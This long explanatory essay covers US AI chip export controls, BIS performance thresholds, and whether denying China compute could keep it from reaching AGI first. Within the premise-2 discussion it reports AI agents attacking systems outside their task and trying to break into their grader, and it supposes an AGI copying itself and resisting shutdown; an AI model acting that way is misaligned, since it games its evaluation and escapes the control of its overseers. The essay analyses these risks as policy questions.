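# Restricting a Rival's Computing Power to Keep It from Reaching AGI First: The Argument and the Evidence

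## What chip export controls restrict, and what AI developers use chips for

Export controls on AI chips bar companies from selling the most powerful AI processors to certain countries without a government licence. The United States introduced them in October 2022, mainly against China, and has revised them several times since. American companies design most leading AI chips, and the rules also apply to chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so the controls cover most of the world's supply.

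The official purpose of the controls is military. They began with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Department of Commerce office that licenses exports. The rule aims to restrict China's access to advanced computing for nuclear weapons development, intelligence collection and surveillance. Some governments and AI companies now make the more ambitious argument that a rival state must not be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and that withholding chips will prevent this. The strength of that argument depends on whether its conclusion follows from its premises and whether its factual premises are true.

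### What a data-centre GPU does

Graphics processing units (GPUs) were originally made to draw video-game images, which requires doing the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once. Neural networks need the same kind of arithmetic. A network is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and running it means repeatedly multiplying the input by those weights and adding up the results.

A data-centre GPU is a GPU built for servers. It has a processor with thousands of small arithmetic units, fast memory that holds the model's weights, and links to neighbouring GPUs so that many can work on one model. Engineers measure its speed in FLOP per second, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a number with a fractional part. A developer's computing power for AI work, or compute, depends on how many chips it has, how fast they are and how long they run.

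Developers use compute in three ways. The best known is the final training run, which produces the model they release. The chips pass text or other data through the network, compare its predictions with the right answers, calculate how each weight contributed to the error, and adjust all the weights slightly. They repeat this for weeks or months. A frontier model (one at or near the highest capability reached anywhere at the time) is far too big for a single GPU, so thousands of GPUs share the work and constantly exchange results. Slow links between the GPUs leave them idle while they wait for data.

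Before the final training run, researchers test changes to the network's design, the mix of data and the training procedure, usually on smaller models, and then check whether the gains persist as the models grow. Many of these experiments fail. A published figure for the final run excludes these experiments, so it is a poor guide to what the model cost to develop. One experiment may need few chips, but a laboratory with more chips can run more experiments at once.

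Inference means running a trained model, whether to serve users or to generate data for further training. It strains the hardware differently than training does. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip must read the weights from memory. Suppose a model has 70 billion weights of one byte each and uses all of them for every token. An Nvidia H100, whose memory delivers 3.35 terabytes a second, can read those 70 gigabytes about 48 times a second, so a single user gets at most about 48 tokens a second, however fast the chip does arithmetic. When the chip serves many users together, each reading of the weights serves all of them, and arithmetic speed matters again. Still, a chip can be weak for training and quite good for inference, which has caused trouble for the people writing the export rules.

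The three uses compete for the same hardware. A developer short of chips can keep its final training run at full size by cutting experiments or turning away customers, so a shortage may not show up first in the size of its largest model.

### How chips turn into training compute

The total compute of a training run is a product of four quantities:

**training compute (FLOP) = number of chips × peak speed of each (FLOP per second) × share of peak achieved × time (seconds)**

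The third term is there because chips never sustain their advertised speed. They sit idle until data arrives from memory or other chips, and they break down. Large runs commonly achieve between a third and a half of that speed.

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 H100s for 90 days at 40 percent of their peak speed. An H100's peak is 989 trillion FLOP per second, and 90 days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the run uses roughly 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The older A100 peaks at 312 trillion FLOP per second. The same run would take about 285 days on 10,000 A100s. The developer would need nearly 32,000 of them to finish in 90 days.

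According to the formula, more chips or more time can always make up for slower chips. But the formula leaves out memory, electricity, money and the links between chips, and the achieved share of peak performance tends to fall as the number of chips rises. Much of the dispute over older hardware is about whether this substitution works in practice.

### The chips in question

The debate is mostly about Nvidia's chips. The A100 dates from 2020 and the H100 from 2022. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, and both belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation. The next generation, Blackwell, includes the B200, and Nvidia announced a further one, Rubin, for 2026. Nvidia also made the A800, H800 and H20 for the Chinese market, each slowed in some respect to comply with the export rules at the time.

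| Chip | Peak speed at 16 bits (teraFLOP/s) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Link bandwidth (GB/s) | Total processing performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 80 | 2.0 | 600 | about 5,000 |
| A800 (cut-down A100) | 312 | 80 | 2.0 | 400 | about 5,000 |
| H100 | 989 | 80 | 3.35 | 900 | about 15,800 |
| H800 (cut-down H100) | 989 | 80 | 3.35 | 400 | about 15,800 |
| H20 (cut-down Hopper) | 148 | 96 | 4.0 | 900 | about 2,370 |
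| H200 | 989 | 141 | 4.8 | 900 | about 15,800 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | about 2,250 | up to 192 | 8.0 | 1,800 | about 36,000 |

These are the peaks Nvidia advertises for its server versions. The last column applies the formula that BIS uses.

The A800 and H800 keep the full arithmetic speed of the originals and lose only link bandwidth. For the H20, Nvidia kept the full link bandwidth and cut the arithmetic speed to less than a sixth of the H100's. The H20's memory is faster than the H100's, so in the inference example above it would generate 57 tokens a second, compared with 48 for the H100.

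### What the rules measure, and why the threshold moved

BIS rates a chip by its "total processing performance", or TPP. The control list in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines it as follows:

**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation**, added up over all the processing units on the chip.

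MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The industry counts each step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed on the data sheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers multiplied. Halving it typically doubles the speed and leaves the product unchanged, so a maker can't change a chip's rating merely by quoting its speed at another precision. If the products differ, the highest one counts. A chip that does 300 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that does 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits.

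The 4,800 threshold has been in the rules from the start, but the conditions attached to it have changed. In October 2022, the new control covered a chip only if it reached 4,800 (on a slightly different definition) and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The A100 met both conditions. The A800 met only the first, because its links had been cut to 400 gigabytes a second, so Nvidia could sell it to China without the new licence. The H800 fell outside the control for the same reason.

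In 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the condition on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. A processing performance score of 4,800 or more was now enough for a chip to be restricted, which brought the A800 and H800 under the controls. BIS explained in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that it had learned of chips outside the 2022 limits with "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

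BIS also added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres (counting only the parts made with advanced manufacturing processes). It is meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips, each under the TPP limit, into the equivalent of a large one. If an H100 were cut into four equal pieces, each would have a TPP just under 4,000 and pass the main test, but its density would still be about 19. The strictest tier covers any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92, so it would include each piece. A lower tier covers chips with either a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

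The H20 falls outside the remaining limits. Its TPP is about 2,370, just short of 2,400, and its density is about 2.9. Neither measure accounts for memory, which is the H20's strength. By February 2025 the control list included high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that sits beside AI processors. But the entry excludes memory already packaged with a chip whose main function is processing, so it did not cover the H20's memory.

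### The rules since October 2022

BIS released the original rule on 7 October 2022 and published it on 13 October; its chip entry took effect on 21 October. Most applications to ship listed chips to China faced a "presumption of denial", meaning BIS would normally refuse them. The rule also restricted equipment for making advanced chips, so that China could not simply replace the imports with its own production.

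The 2023 revision appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, on 25 October and took effect on 17 November. Besides changing the thresholds, BIS extended the licence requirement to many other countries through which chips might reach China, and to Chinese-owned companies wherever they operate. That last point became unclear later on. BIS settled it with guidance on 31 May 2026, which *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes: a Chinese company's overseas subsidiary still needs a licence. ("D:5" is the Bureau's code for countries under a US arms embargo, China among them.)

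In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its broadest rule so far, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It revised the chip controls, added a control on the weights of certain advanced models, and would have set up a worldwide licensing system with different tiers of countries. The rule formally took effect on 13 January, but exporters had until mid-May to comply, 120 days after its publication on 15 January, according to the Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS did not formally remove most of the text until November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026),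 an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and the company announced a charge of $5.5 billion. In July the government said it would grant the licences, and in August it agreed to do so in return for 15 percent of the revenue.

Allowing H200 sales was a bigger step, since the chip has more than six times the H20's TPP. On 8 December 2025 President Trump said that he would allow sales to approved Chinese customers, with the United States taking 25 percent. On 15 January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) came into force. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 meets both limits and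 the B200 fails both. Exporters still need a licence for the H200, because BIS did not raise the 4,800 TPP threshold, but they are now more likely to get one.

The conditions are strict on paper. Exports of a given chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume shipped to customers in the United States, and they may not delay American orders. An independent American laboratory has to test samples from the shipments, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips over a network. Because the case-by-case policy applies only to exports from the United States, chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States first, where they incur a 25 percent tariff.

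A US licence alone did not ensure that Nvidia's H200 chips reached China. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that the first deliveries had arrived, after China introduced import licences of its own. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, but Beijing had restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. The H200 therefore remains eligible for a US licence, but Nvidia ships none to China. At least part of the earlier shortfall was China's own decision, and estimates of what the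 American controls achieve have to exclude that part.

All of these rules depend on where a chip goes or who buys it, but a Chinese company could also rent time on chips in, say, Malaysia, an arrangement known as remote access. In the 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded to a comment about this problem by saying that it shared the concern and was still considering what to do. Three years later, BIS announced a rule in a press release dated 15 November 2026, filed the text for public inspection on 16 November and published it on 19 November, with immediate effect. The title of the press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), uses the administration's term for AI in general. According to the press release, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Chris McGuire, a former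 State Department official quoted in TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, took this as a sign that the Commerce Department had resisted the rule.

The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if the supplier knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to Chinese companies. "Significant" means a combined TPP above 12,000,000, at one site or across several linked ones, according to Morrison Foerster. This is about 760 H200s, or a thirteenth of the 10,000-chip training run calculated above. Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned customers. Data centres already renting out more than the threshold to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence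 or face restrictions on future supplies.

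## The argument for restricting a rival's compute, premise by premise

People who want to withhold chips from China so that it won't build AGI first usually state the conclusion and one or two of the reasons. The full argument has six premises:

1. AGI is near enough to plan for, and whoever builds it first gains a large and lasting advantage.
2. This rival's being first would be worse than the alternative.
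3. What an AI system can do depends strongly on compute.
4. Export controls greatly reduce the rival's compute.
5. The resulting delay comes in time to change who is first.
6. The delay is worth its costs, and no better means exists.

The conclusion needs all six premises. If being first brings no lasting advantage, denying it to the rival achieves little. If the rival would use AGI no worse than anyone else, it doesn't matter who gets there first. Restricting chips won't stop a rival that can reach AGI with few of them, or one that can evade the controls. A two-year delay changes nothing if AGI is fifteen years away and the rival has its own chip industry by then. Even restrictions that succeed in delaying the rival can do more harm than good.

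Someone who gives each premise an 80 percent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, should give all six together a chance of about 26 percent (0.8⁶). At 90 percent each, the figure is 53 percent. These figures are rough because the premises can be partly true, but they show that an argument can be doubtful even when each of its premises is plausible. If a premise is false, the controls may still be justified on other grounds, such as the military purpose that BIS gave in 2022, which does not depend on AGI or a race.

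The case for chip controls also assumes, without saying so, that the rival is racing to AGI or soon will be, since a country that isn't trying to be first probably won't be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, list the same assumption about "some other actor" when they reconstruct the case for racing. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that China is trying to be first. They see none of the secrecy that marked the nuclear arms race, and little public sign that Beijing wants to beat the United States to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how American technology companies have used the idea of a race to argue for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation.

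On the other side, Tarun Chhabra, head of national security at the AI company Anthropic, told a Senate subcommittee that Xi Jinping had urged his party in April 2025 to "firmly seize the initiative in AI". *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), Chhabra's testimony, treats this as a commitment to lead. But Xi's phrase is equally consistent with wanting a strong AI industry and with trying to reach AGI first. The evidence that China is racing is therefore weak. This weakens the argument less than one might expect, because its best-known advocate worries about China merely catching up.

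### What the advocates claim

That advocate is Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the conclusion because it competes with the Chinese laboratories whose chip supply it wants to cut. This is a reason to check the premises carefully, but it isn't evidence that they are false.

Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that the export controls had not failed. Many commentators had concluded that they had, because in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released models close to the American frontier at a low reported cost. Amodei predicted that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would require millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get millions of chips, both it and the United States would have such systems, in a "bipolar" world. Otherwise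 the world would be "unipolar", at least for a while, with only the United States and its allies having them.

Amodei said it was unclear how long that lead would last. He claimed only "at least the possibility" that AI systems would help build better AI systems and so turn a temporary lead into a durable one. He wanted the controls only to prevent authoritarian countries from gaining military dominance, and thought those countries should still share in AI's scientific and medical benefits.

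Amodei thought China could win from a tie, so his bipolar case does not depend on who is first. He thought China might put more talent, capital and attention into military uses, and that it has a large industrial base to build on. If he is right, delaying China by a few months would not remove the danger. The controls would have to keep China from parity for as long as parity was dangerous, which is much harder than reaching AGI first.

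By September 2026 Amodei was more worried about the speed of AI progress itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls on AI companies to slow down so that safety work can keep up. But he says companies in democracies can slow only by as much as they lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), a limit that Bauschard (2026) describes and criticises in *The Race to What?*. In the passage that Bauschard quotes, Amodei agrees with the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". His first reason is that the Chinese projects "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing", meaning the risk that an AI pursues goals its makers never intended. His second is that even if the projects avoid those risks, they will be able to dominate democracies militarily, for example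 with AI-driven drones.

Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the essay also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. In November, Amodei (2026) again combined a slowdown at home with firm export controls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

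Bessent said in September that if China pulled away in AI, "nothing else would matter", according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026).

Anthropic's own policy paper, *2028*, published in May 2026, is more guarded. It warns that calling the competition a race can give "the false impression that there is a finish line". Anthropic expects a continuing contest over who has the most capable models, who adopts them fastest at home, who supplies them to the rest of the world, and who stays politically stable while AI disrupts the economy. It considers capability the most important of these, but thinks a country slightly behind in models could make up for it by adopting them faster. Chhabra likewise conceded to the Senate that the United States could "lose the marathon" even if it sprinted ahead on frontier models.

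Yet the paper relies on something close to a first-mover advantage. Anthropic argues that a laboratory with more compute can run more experiments and find better algorithms, and that its better models speed up the next round of research, so an advantage in compute would grow into "a durable lead in AI itself". The company wants to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. If leads compound like this, an early lead could be enormously valuable even without a finish line; otherwise, being ahead in 2028 is worth about as much as being ahead in any other year.

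### Four worries that call for different policies

Advocates often run together four separate worries about Chinese AI. Only one of them depends on all six premises.

The danger is domination, in which a rival builds AGI and uses it to put itself permanently beyond challenge. Writers on the subject call such a position a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as an advantage large enough "to achieve complete world domination". If the danger is real, it would justify withholding chips on a large scale and at great expense until the danger of a rival's monopoly had passed. It would not justify continuing once several countries had AGI and none could dominate the others.

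A close race is itself dangerous. Anthropic argues that if Chinese laboratories are level with American ones, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. This would justify creating a wide gap only if the leader then slowed down to be careful. An agreement to slow down, if both sides could verify it, would address the same worry. The danger of a close race also doesn't settle which country should be ahead.

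Military use of AI is a concern even without AGI. According to Anthropic, the Chinese armed forces already buy commercial AI systems and use DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks. This concern would justify controls with no end date, covering the chips that run models as well as the chips that train them. But a general chip shortage is poorly suited to limiting military use, because a government can give its army priority, so civilian users will run short long before the army does.

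Misuse of openly released models has even less to do with who reaches AGI first. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model and remove its safeguards, including people who want help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The natural remedy is rules on testing and publication that apply to all developers, including American ones. Chip controls help only by making the published models weaker. The risk from Chinese models may also be shrinking, since Anthropic observes that Chinese laboratories seem to be starting to keep their best models private.

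### Whether AGI is near, and whether being first matters

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (February 2026) argued that superintelligence was not near. It accepted that a chip blockade might have made sense if superintelligence were imminent and only American chips could produce it. But it argued that progress had stalled, because scaling up models seemed "to have hit a wall", with modest gains on selected benchmarks. Recent improvements had come from useful applications, such as Anthropic's coding tool. Leading models had become so alike that some industry analysts called them commodities, and the Chinese company Zhipu had built a model with similar coding ability using only Chinese chips.

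The claim of a plateau was soon out of date. In April Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks without human help. Using it, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. In September Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work to build their successors. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) says this process, called recursive self-improvement, is now "at the heart of this debate" over technology controls.

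Fast progress does not prove that AGI is close. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they see "a growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers written by frontier AI agents. This gap is serious because full recursive self-improvement would require open-ended research, but similar gaps have closed quickly before. A government has good reason to plan for AGI within a few years, but not to count on it.

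The other half of premise 1, that being first brings a large and lasting advantage, is harder to defend. Suppose a Chinese laboratory builds the first AGI on 1 March and an American laboratory builds an equally good one on 1 April. During March the Americans have a model that is only slightly weaker. China can use that month to launch cyberattacks, design weapons and set its AGI to work on a better version. But manufacturing thousands of weapons takes much longer than designing one, and if the two countries keep improving at the same rate, China stays just one month ahead. China gains very little from being first unless it does something in March that the United States can't reverse or copy in April.

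So being first gives the leader the advantage only if its lead grows or it does something irreversible before the other side catches up.

The advantage of a one-month lead depends on the pace of progress. If capability, by some measure, doubles every six months, a country one month ahead is about 12 percent more capable than its rival (2^(1/6) ≈ 1.12). If capability doubles every month, the leader is twice as capable. If recursive self-improvement made it double every week, the leader would be roughly twenty times as capable. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essays did much to popularise the idea of a race, had this kind of acceleration in mind. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage in which he considered it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive".

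Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether anyone could get far enough ahead to gain a decisive advantage. If levels of capability were numbered, a country might need to be at level 30 while its rival was at level 15. Advocates of racing seem to imagine instead that AI at a certain level would give its owner a decisive advantage even over rivals just below that level. A rival that was falling behind could also steal the leader's model weights (which AI companies can't yet protect against a determined state), train its own models on the leader's outputs, or sabotage the leader's data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that these arguments aren't conclusive, since AI might also strengthen the leader's defences.

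Military dominance has even stricter requirements. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) identifies two. First, the jump in military capability must be so abrupt that other states can neither match nor interrupt it, because if capability grows gradually they will build their own systems and keep up. Second, the new AI must undermine nuclear deterrence, which means removing a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. Nobody has evidence that settles whether superintelligence could do this. Some analysts think it could, by locating submarines and mobile launchers or by perfecting missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon, cited by Rendall and colleagues, argues that even a superintelligence would find countermeasures hard to overcome.

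Bauschard objects that the idea of a lead is vague, and asks "Lead in what?" A country can lead in benchmark scores, cyber offence, cyber defence, robotics, manufacturing or the use of AI in its institutions, and no one country need lead in all of them. An American company might release the best model in September and a Chinese company a better one in October. In his view, the lead that matters is a specific difference in what one side can do to the other, such as China being able to launch cyberattacks that American systems can't detect, counter or recover from. He adds that AI-driven drones also require minerals, factories, trained engineers and supply chains, which a better model doesn't supply by itself.

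This is a good objection to the claim that a lead in models is a lead in power, but it does not clearly help the opponents of chip controls. Chhabra puts China's manufacturing and defence-industrial base at more than twice the size of America's, and its shipbuilding capacity at more than 200 times America's. If factories matter as much as Bauschard suggests, China gains more than the United States from parity in AI, which is what Amodei feared in January 2025. The objection is therefore a reason to worry less about who is first and more about a tie.

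Kapoor and colleagues give a more general reason to doubt that a short lead is decisive. They believe the speed of AI's effects on society will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what the models can do. In medicine, for example, AI might speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators found a way to shorten them. The idea goes back to Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which describes AI as transformative but still a normal technology, like electricity and the internet. If an economy takes a decade to absorb a new capability, getting it six months early makes little difference, and skill at adopting it would matter more.

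Anthropic disagrees about military uses, arguing that a government could field a newly capable model within weeks. This is plausible for cyberattacks, because the attacker needs only software and computers and doesn't need the consent of the organisations it attacks. It is much less plausible for drones, because they have to be manufactured. Premise 1 is therefore strongest for a lead that widens because AI is doing the research and for a sudden advantage in cyberattack. The case that being first is decisive is weak for economic dominance or for a conventional war won with better models.

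### Whether it would be worse for China to be first

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish between "worse" for the United States and "worse" for the world. Any state has reason to fear an opponent with a decisive advantage, whatever that opponent's political system. By this reasoning, China has the same grounds for holding back the United States. Only the claim about the world can show an outsider why the United States should be ahead, and that claim requires evidence about how each country would behave.

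Anthropic bases its case mainly on repression. Authoritarian governments have always needed large numbers of people to watch, report on and arrest others, which has limited how far repression could go. AI could take over much of that work. In Xinjiang, Chinese security services already combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications, and China exports such technology to other autocracies. Given the CCP's record, it is reasonable to expect that it would use more capable AI to tighten control over its own citizens, and possibly over other people.

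Critics mostly accept this but question the American side of the comparison. Nonzero's *Winning the AI Race Could Be Bad* (2026) grants for the sake of argument that a Chinese victory would be distinctively worrying, then asks why an American one would not also be worrying in a different way, citing President Trump's use of force against Iran and Venezuela. The usual answer is that voters and courts can restrain an American government, while nobody in China can vote the CCP out. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would erode this difference, because an AI powerful enough to dominate foreign states would also give its controllers unprecedented power at home, probably more than democratic checks could contain. The moral case for an American lead is therefore most convincing for AI much less powerful than premise 1 assumes.

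The comparison also leaves out other possible outcomes. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* (2025) says an American AI dystopia would be preferable to a Chinese one if forced to choose, but denies that these are the only two choices. Both countries might have AGI at about the same time, or might agree to build it later. Defending premise 2 requires showing that a Chinese lead is worse than whatever would really happen instead.

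Advocates also cite safety practices. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and that none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested DeepSeek's R1-0528 model with a common method of bypassing safeguards. The model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

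The difference is large, but it concerns whether a model refuses to help bad people and is little evidence of whether the developer could keep control of an AGI. The evidence about control in Amodei's September essay comes from American companies. He wrote the essay partly in response to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that was grading them. He adds that similar, less severe incidents have occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. These incidents are hard to reconcile with his statement that American companies are "carefully preventing" the alignment risks that Chinese projects will run. American developers may well be more careful, but they have not yet shown that they can solve the problem.

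Suppose the first AGI escapes its maker's control. It copies itself to other computers, resists attempts to shut it down and pursues goals that nobody gave it. Whether the laboratory was in Beijing or San Francisco then matters little, since neither government is in charge. Rendall and colleagues argue that any analysis of an AI race that ignores this possibility is "drastically incomplete".

A simple calculation shows how far this weakens premise 2. Let *p* be the probability that the maker loses control of the first AGI, and assume for now that it is the same in both countries. An uncontrolled AGI is equally bad wherever it comes from, so that part of the expected harm cancels out, leaving:

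**extra expected harm if China is first = (1 − p) × (harm from a Chinese-controlled AGI − harm from an American-controlled AGI)**

The difference between the two governments keeps nine-tenths of its weight if *p* is 10 percent, but only four-tenths if *p* is 60 percent. The premise still holds when *p* is higher, but it matters less.

An American victory can be worse than a Chinese one if the American AGI is more likely to escape human control. In an example with invented numbers, an uncontrolled AGI does 100 units of harm, a Chinese-controlled one 40 and an American-controlled one 5. A Chinese AGI with a 10 percent risk of loss of control then has an expected harm of 46, and an American AGI is worse than that if its own risk is above about 43 percent. If loss of control is scored at 1,000 instead, because it could mean human extinction, the threshold falls to about 13 percent. The exact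 threshold depends on the numbers, but any reasonable choice produces one.

Premises 1 and 2 are also in tension. Katzke and Futerman point out that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage only if its capabilities grew extremely fast, which is also when its makers would be most likely to lose control of it. Faster growth makes being first more important, but it also makes it matter less who is first, because whoever it is becomes more likely to lose control. The argument for the controls therefore requires progress to be fast enough for a lead to be valuable but slow enough for the leader to stay in control.

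Unlike racing, chip controls can ease this tension, because they slow the rival without requiring the United States to hurry. Amodei argues that the United States should use them to keep its lead, then give up part of that lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that the Trump administration wants "global AI dominance" and has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned, so it may not use the lead that way. Premise 2 is plausible if an American developer uses the extra time to reduce the risk of losing control. If the developer uses it to go faster, the premise depends entirely on the difference between the two governments, and a high enough risk of losing control would outweigh that difference.

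## How much a model's capability depends on computing power

The third premise, that an AI system's capabilities depend strongly on compute, can mean three things, and chip controls would work differently in each case.

The claim that capability depends on computing power can mean that every capability requires a minimum amount of compute. Keeping a rival below the minimum for AGI would then keep it from AGI altogether. The claim can also mean that models get predictably better as developers use more compute, so a rival with fewer chips builds a worse model, or builds the same one later. Or it can mean that researchers need compute to run the experiments through which they find better methods. A rival short of chips would then also learn more slowly, and could fall further behind each year.

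Strong evidence shows that models improve predictably with compute, at least in the stage of training that researchers measure best. Compute clearly matters for research too, though nobody knows exactly how much. At any given moment, reaching a given capability takes some minimum amount of compute, but that minimum falls too fast for the case for restrictions to depend on it.

### Scaling laws and diminishing returns

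A language model's training begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. Researchers score its predictions by their loss, which is lower when the predictions are better. If the model gave a probability of *p* to the token that came next, the loss on that token is −ln *p*. The model's overall loss is the average over many tokens.

Loss falls along a smooth curve as compute rises. Researchers call such a curve a scaling law. They can fit it to small models and use it to forecast how well a much larger one will do. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted this formula to the results:

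**loss = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28**

N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The 1.69 never goes away, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Pretraining takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute must choose between a bigger model and more text. If it makes the best choice, the formula reduces to:

**loss ≈ 1.69 + k / (compute)^0.154**

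where k is a constant. Ten times the compute removes about 30 percent of the avoidable loss, meaning the part above 1.69.

For a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which takes 10,000 H100s about 90 days, the formula gives a loss of 1.82. With a tenth of the compute the loss is 1.88, and with ten times the compute it is 1.78. The first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.056. The second requires ten times as much additional compute as the first and lowers the loss by only 0.039.

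Because of these diminishing returns, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute has a model that predicts text only slightly worse than the leader's, but the developer needs ten times as many chips to eliminate the difference. Small differences in loss can also go with large differences in ability. By Anthropic's own measure, which uses a different scale, loss fell by only about a quarter between the first Claude model in 2023 and Claude Fable 5.2 in 2026.

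Broader measures of capability have a simpler relationship to compute. The research group Epoch AI combines scores on many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. As a first approximation, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* treats capability on such a scale as rising linearly with the logarithm of training compute, so each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would therefore stay the same number of points behind, however much compute both had.

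### What pretraining loss misses

Reinforcement learning follows pretraining. The model attempts maths, programming and other tasks, a program or another model marks the attempts, and the training makes successful behaviour more likely. This is how models learn to reason through a problem in steps and to notice their own mistakes. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect any of this, because developers measure it before reinforcement learning starts.

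Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, raised this as an objection to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wanted AI companies to set common limits on development based partly on loss. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and one of the researchers who first described scaling laws for language models. To support the objection he compared the loss of several models with their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. The Chinese technology site 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives the figures:

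| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0.279 | 140.5 |

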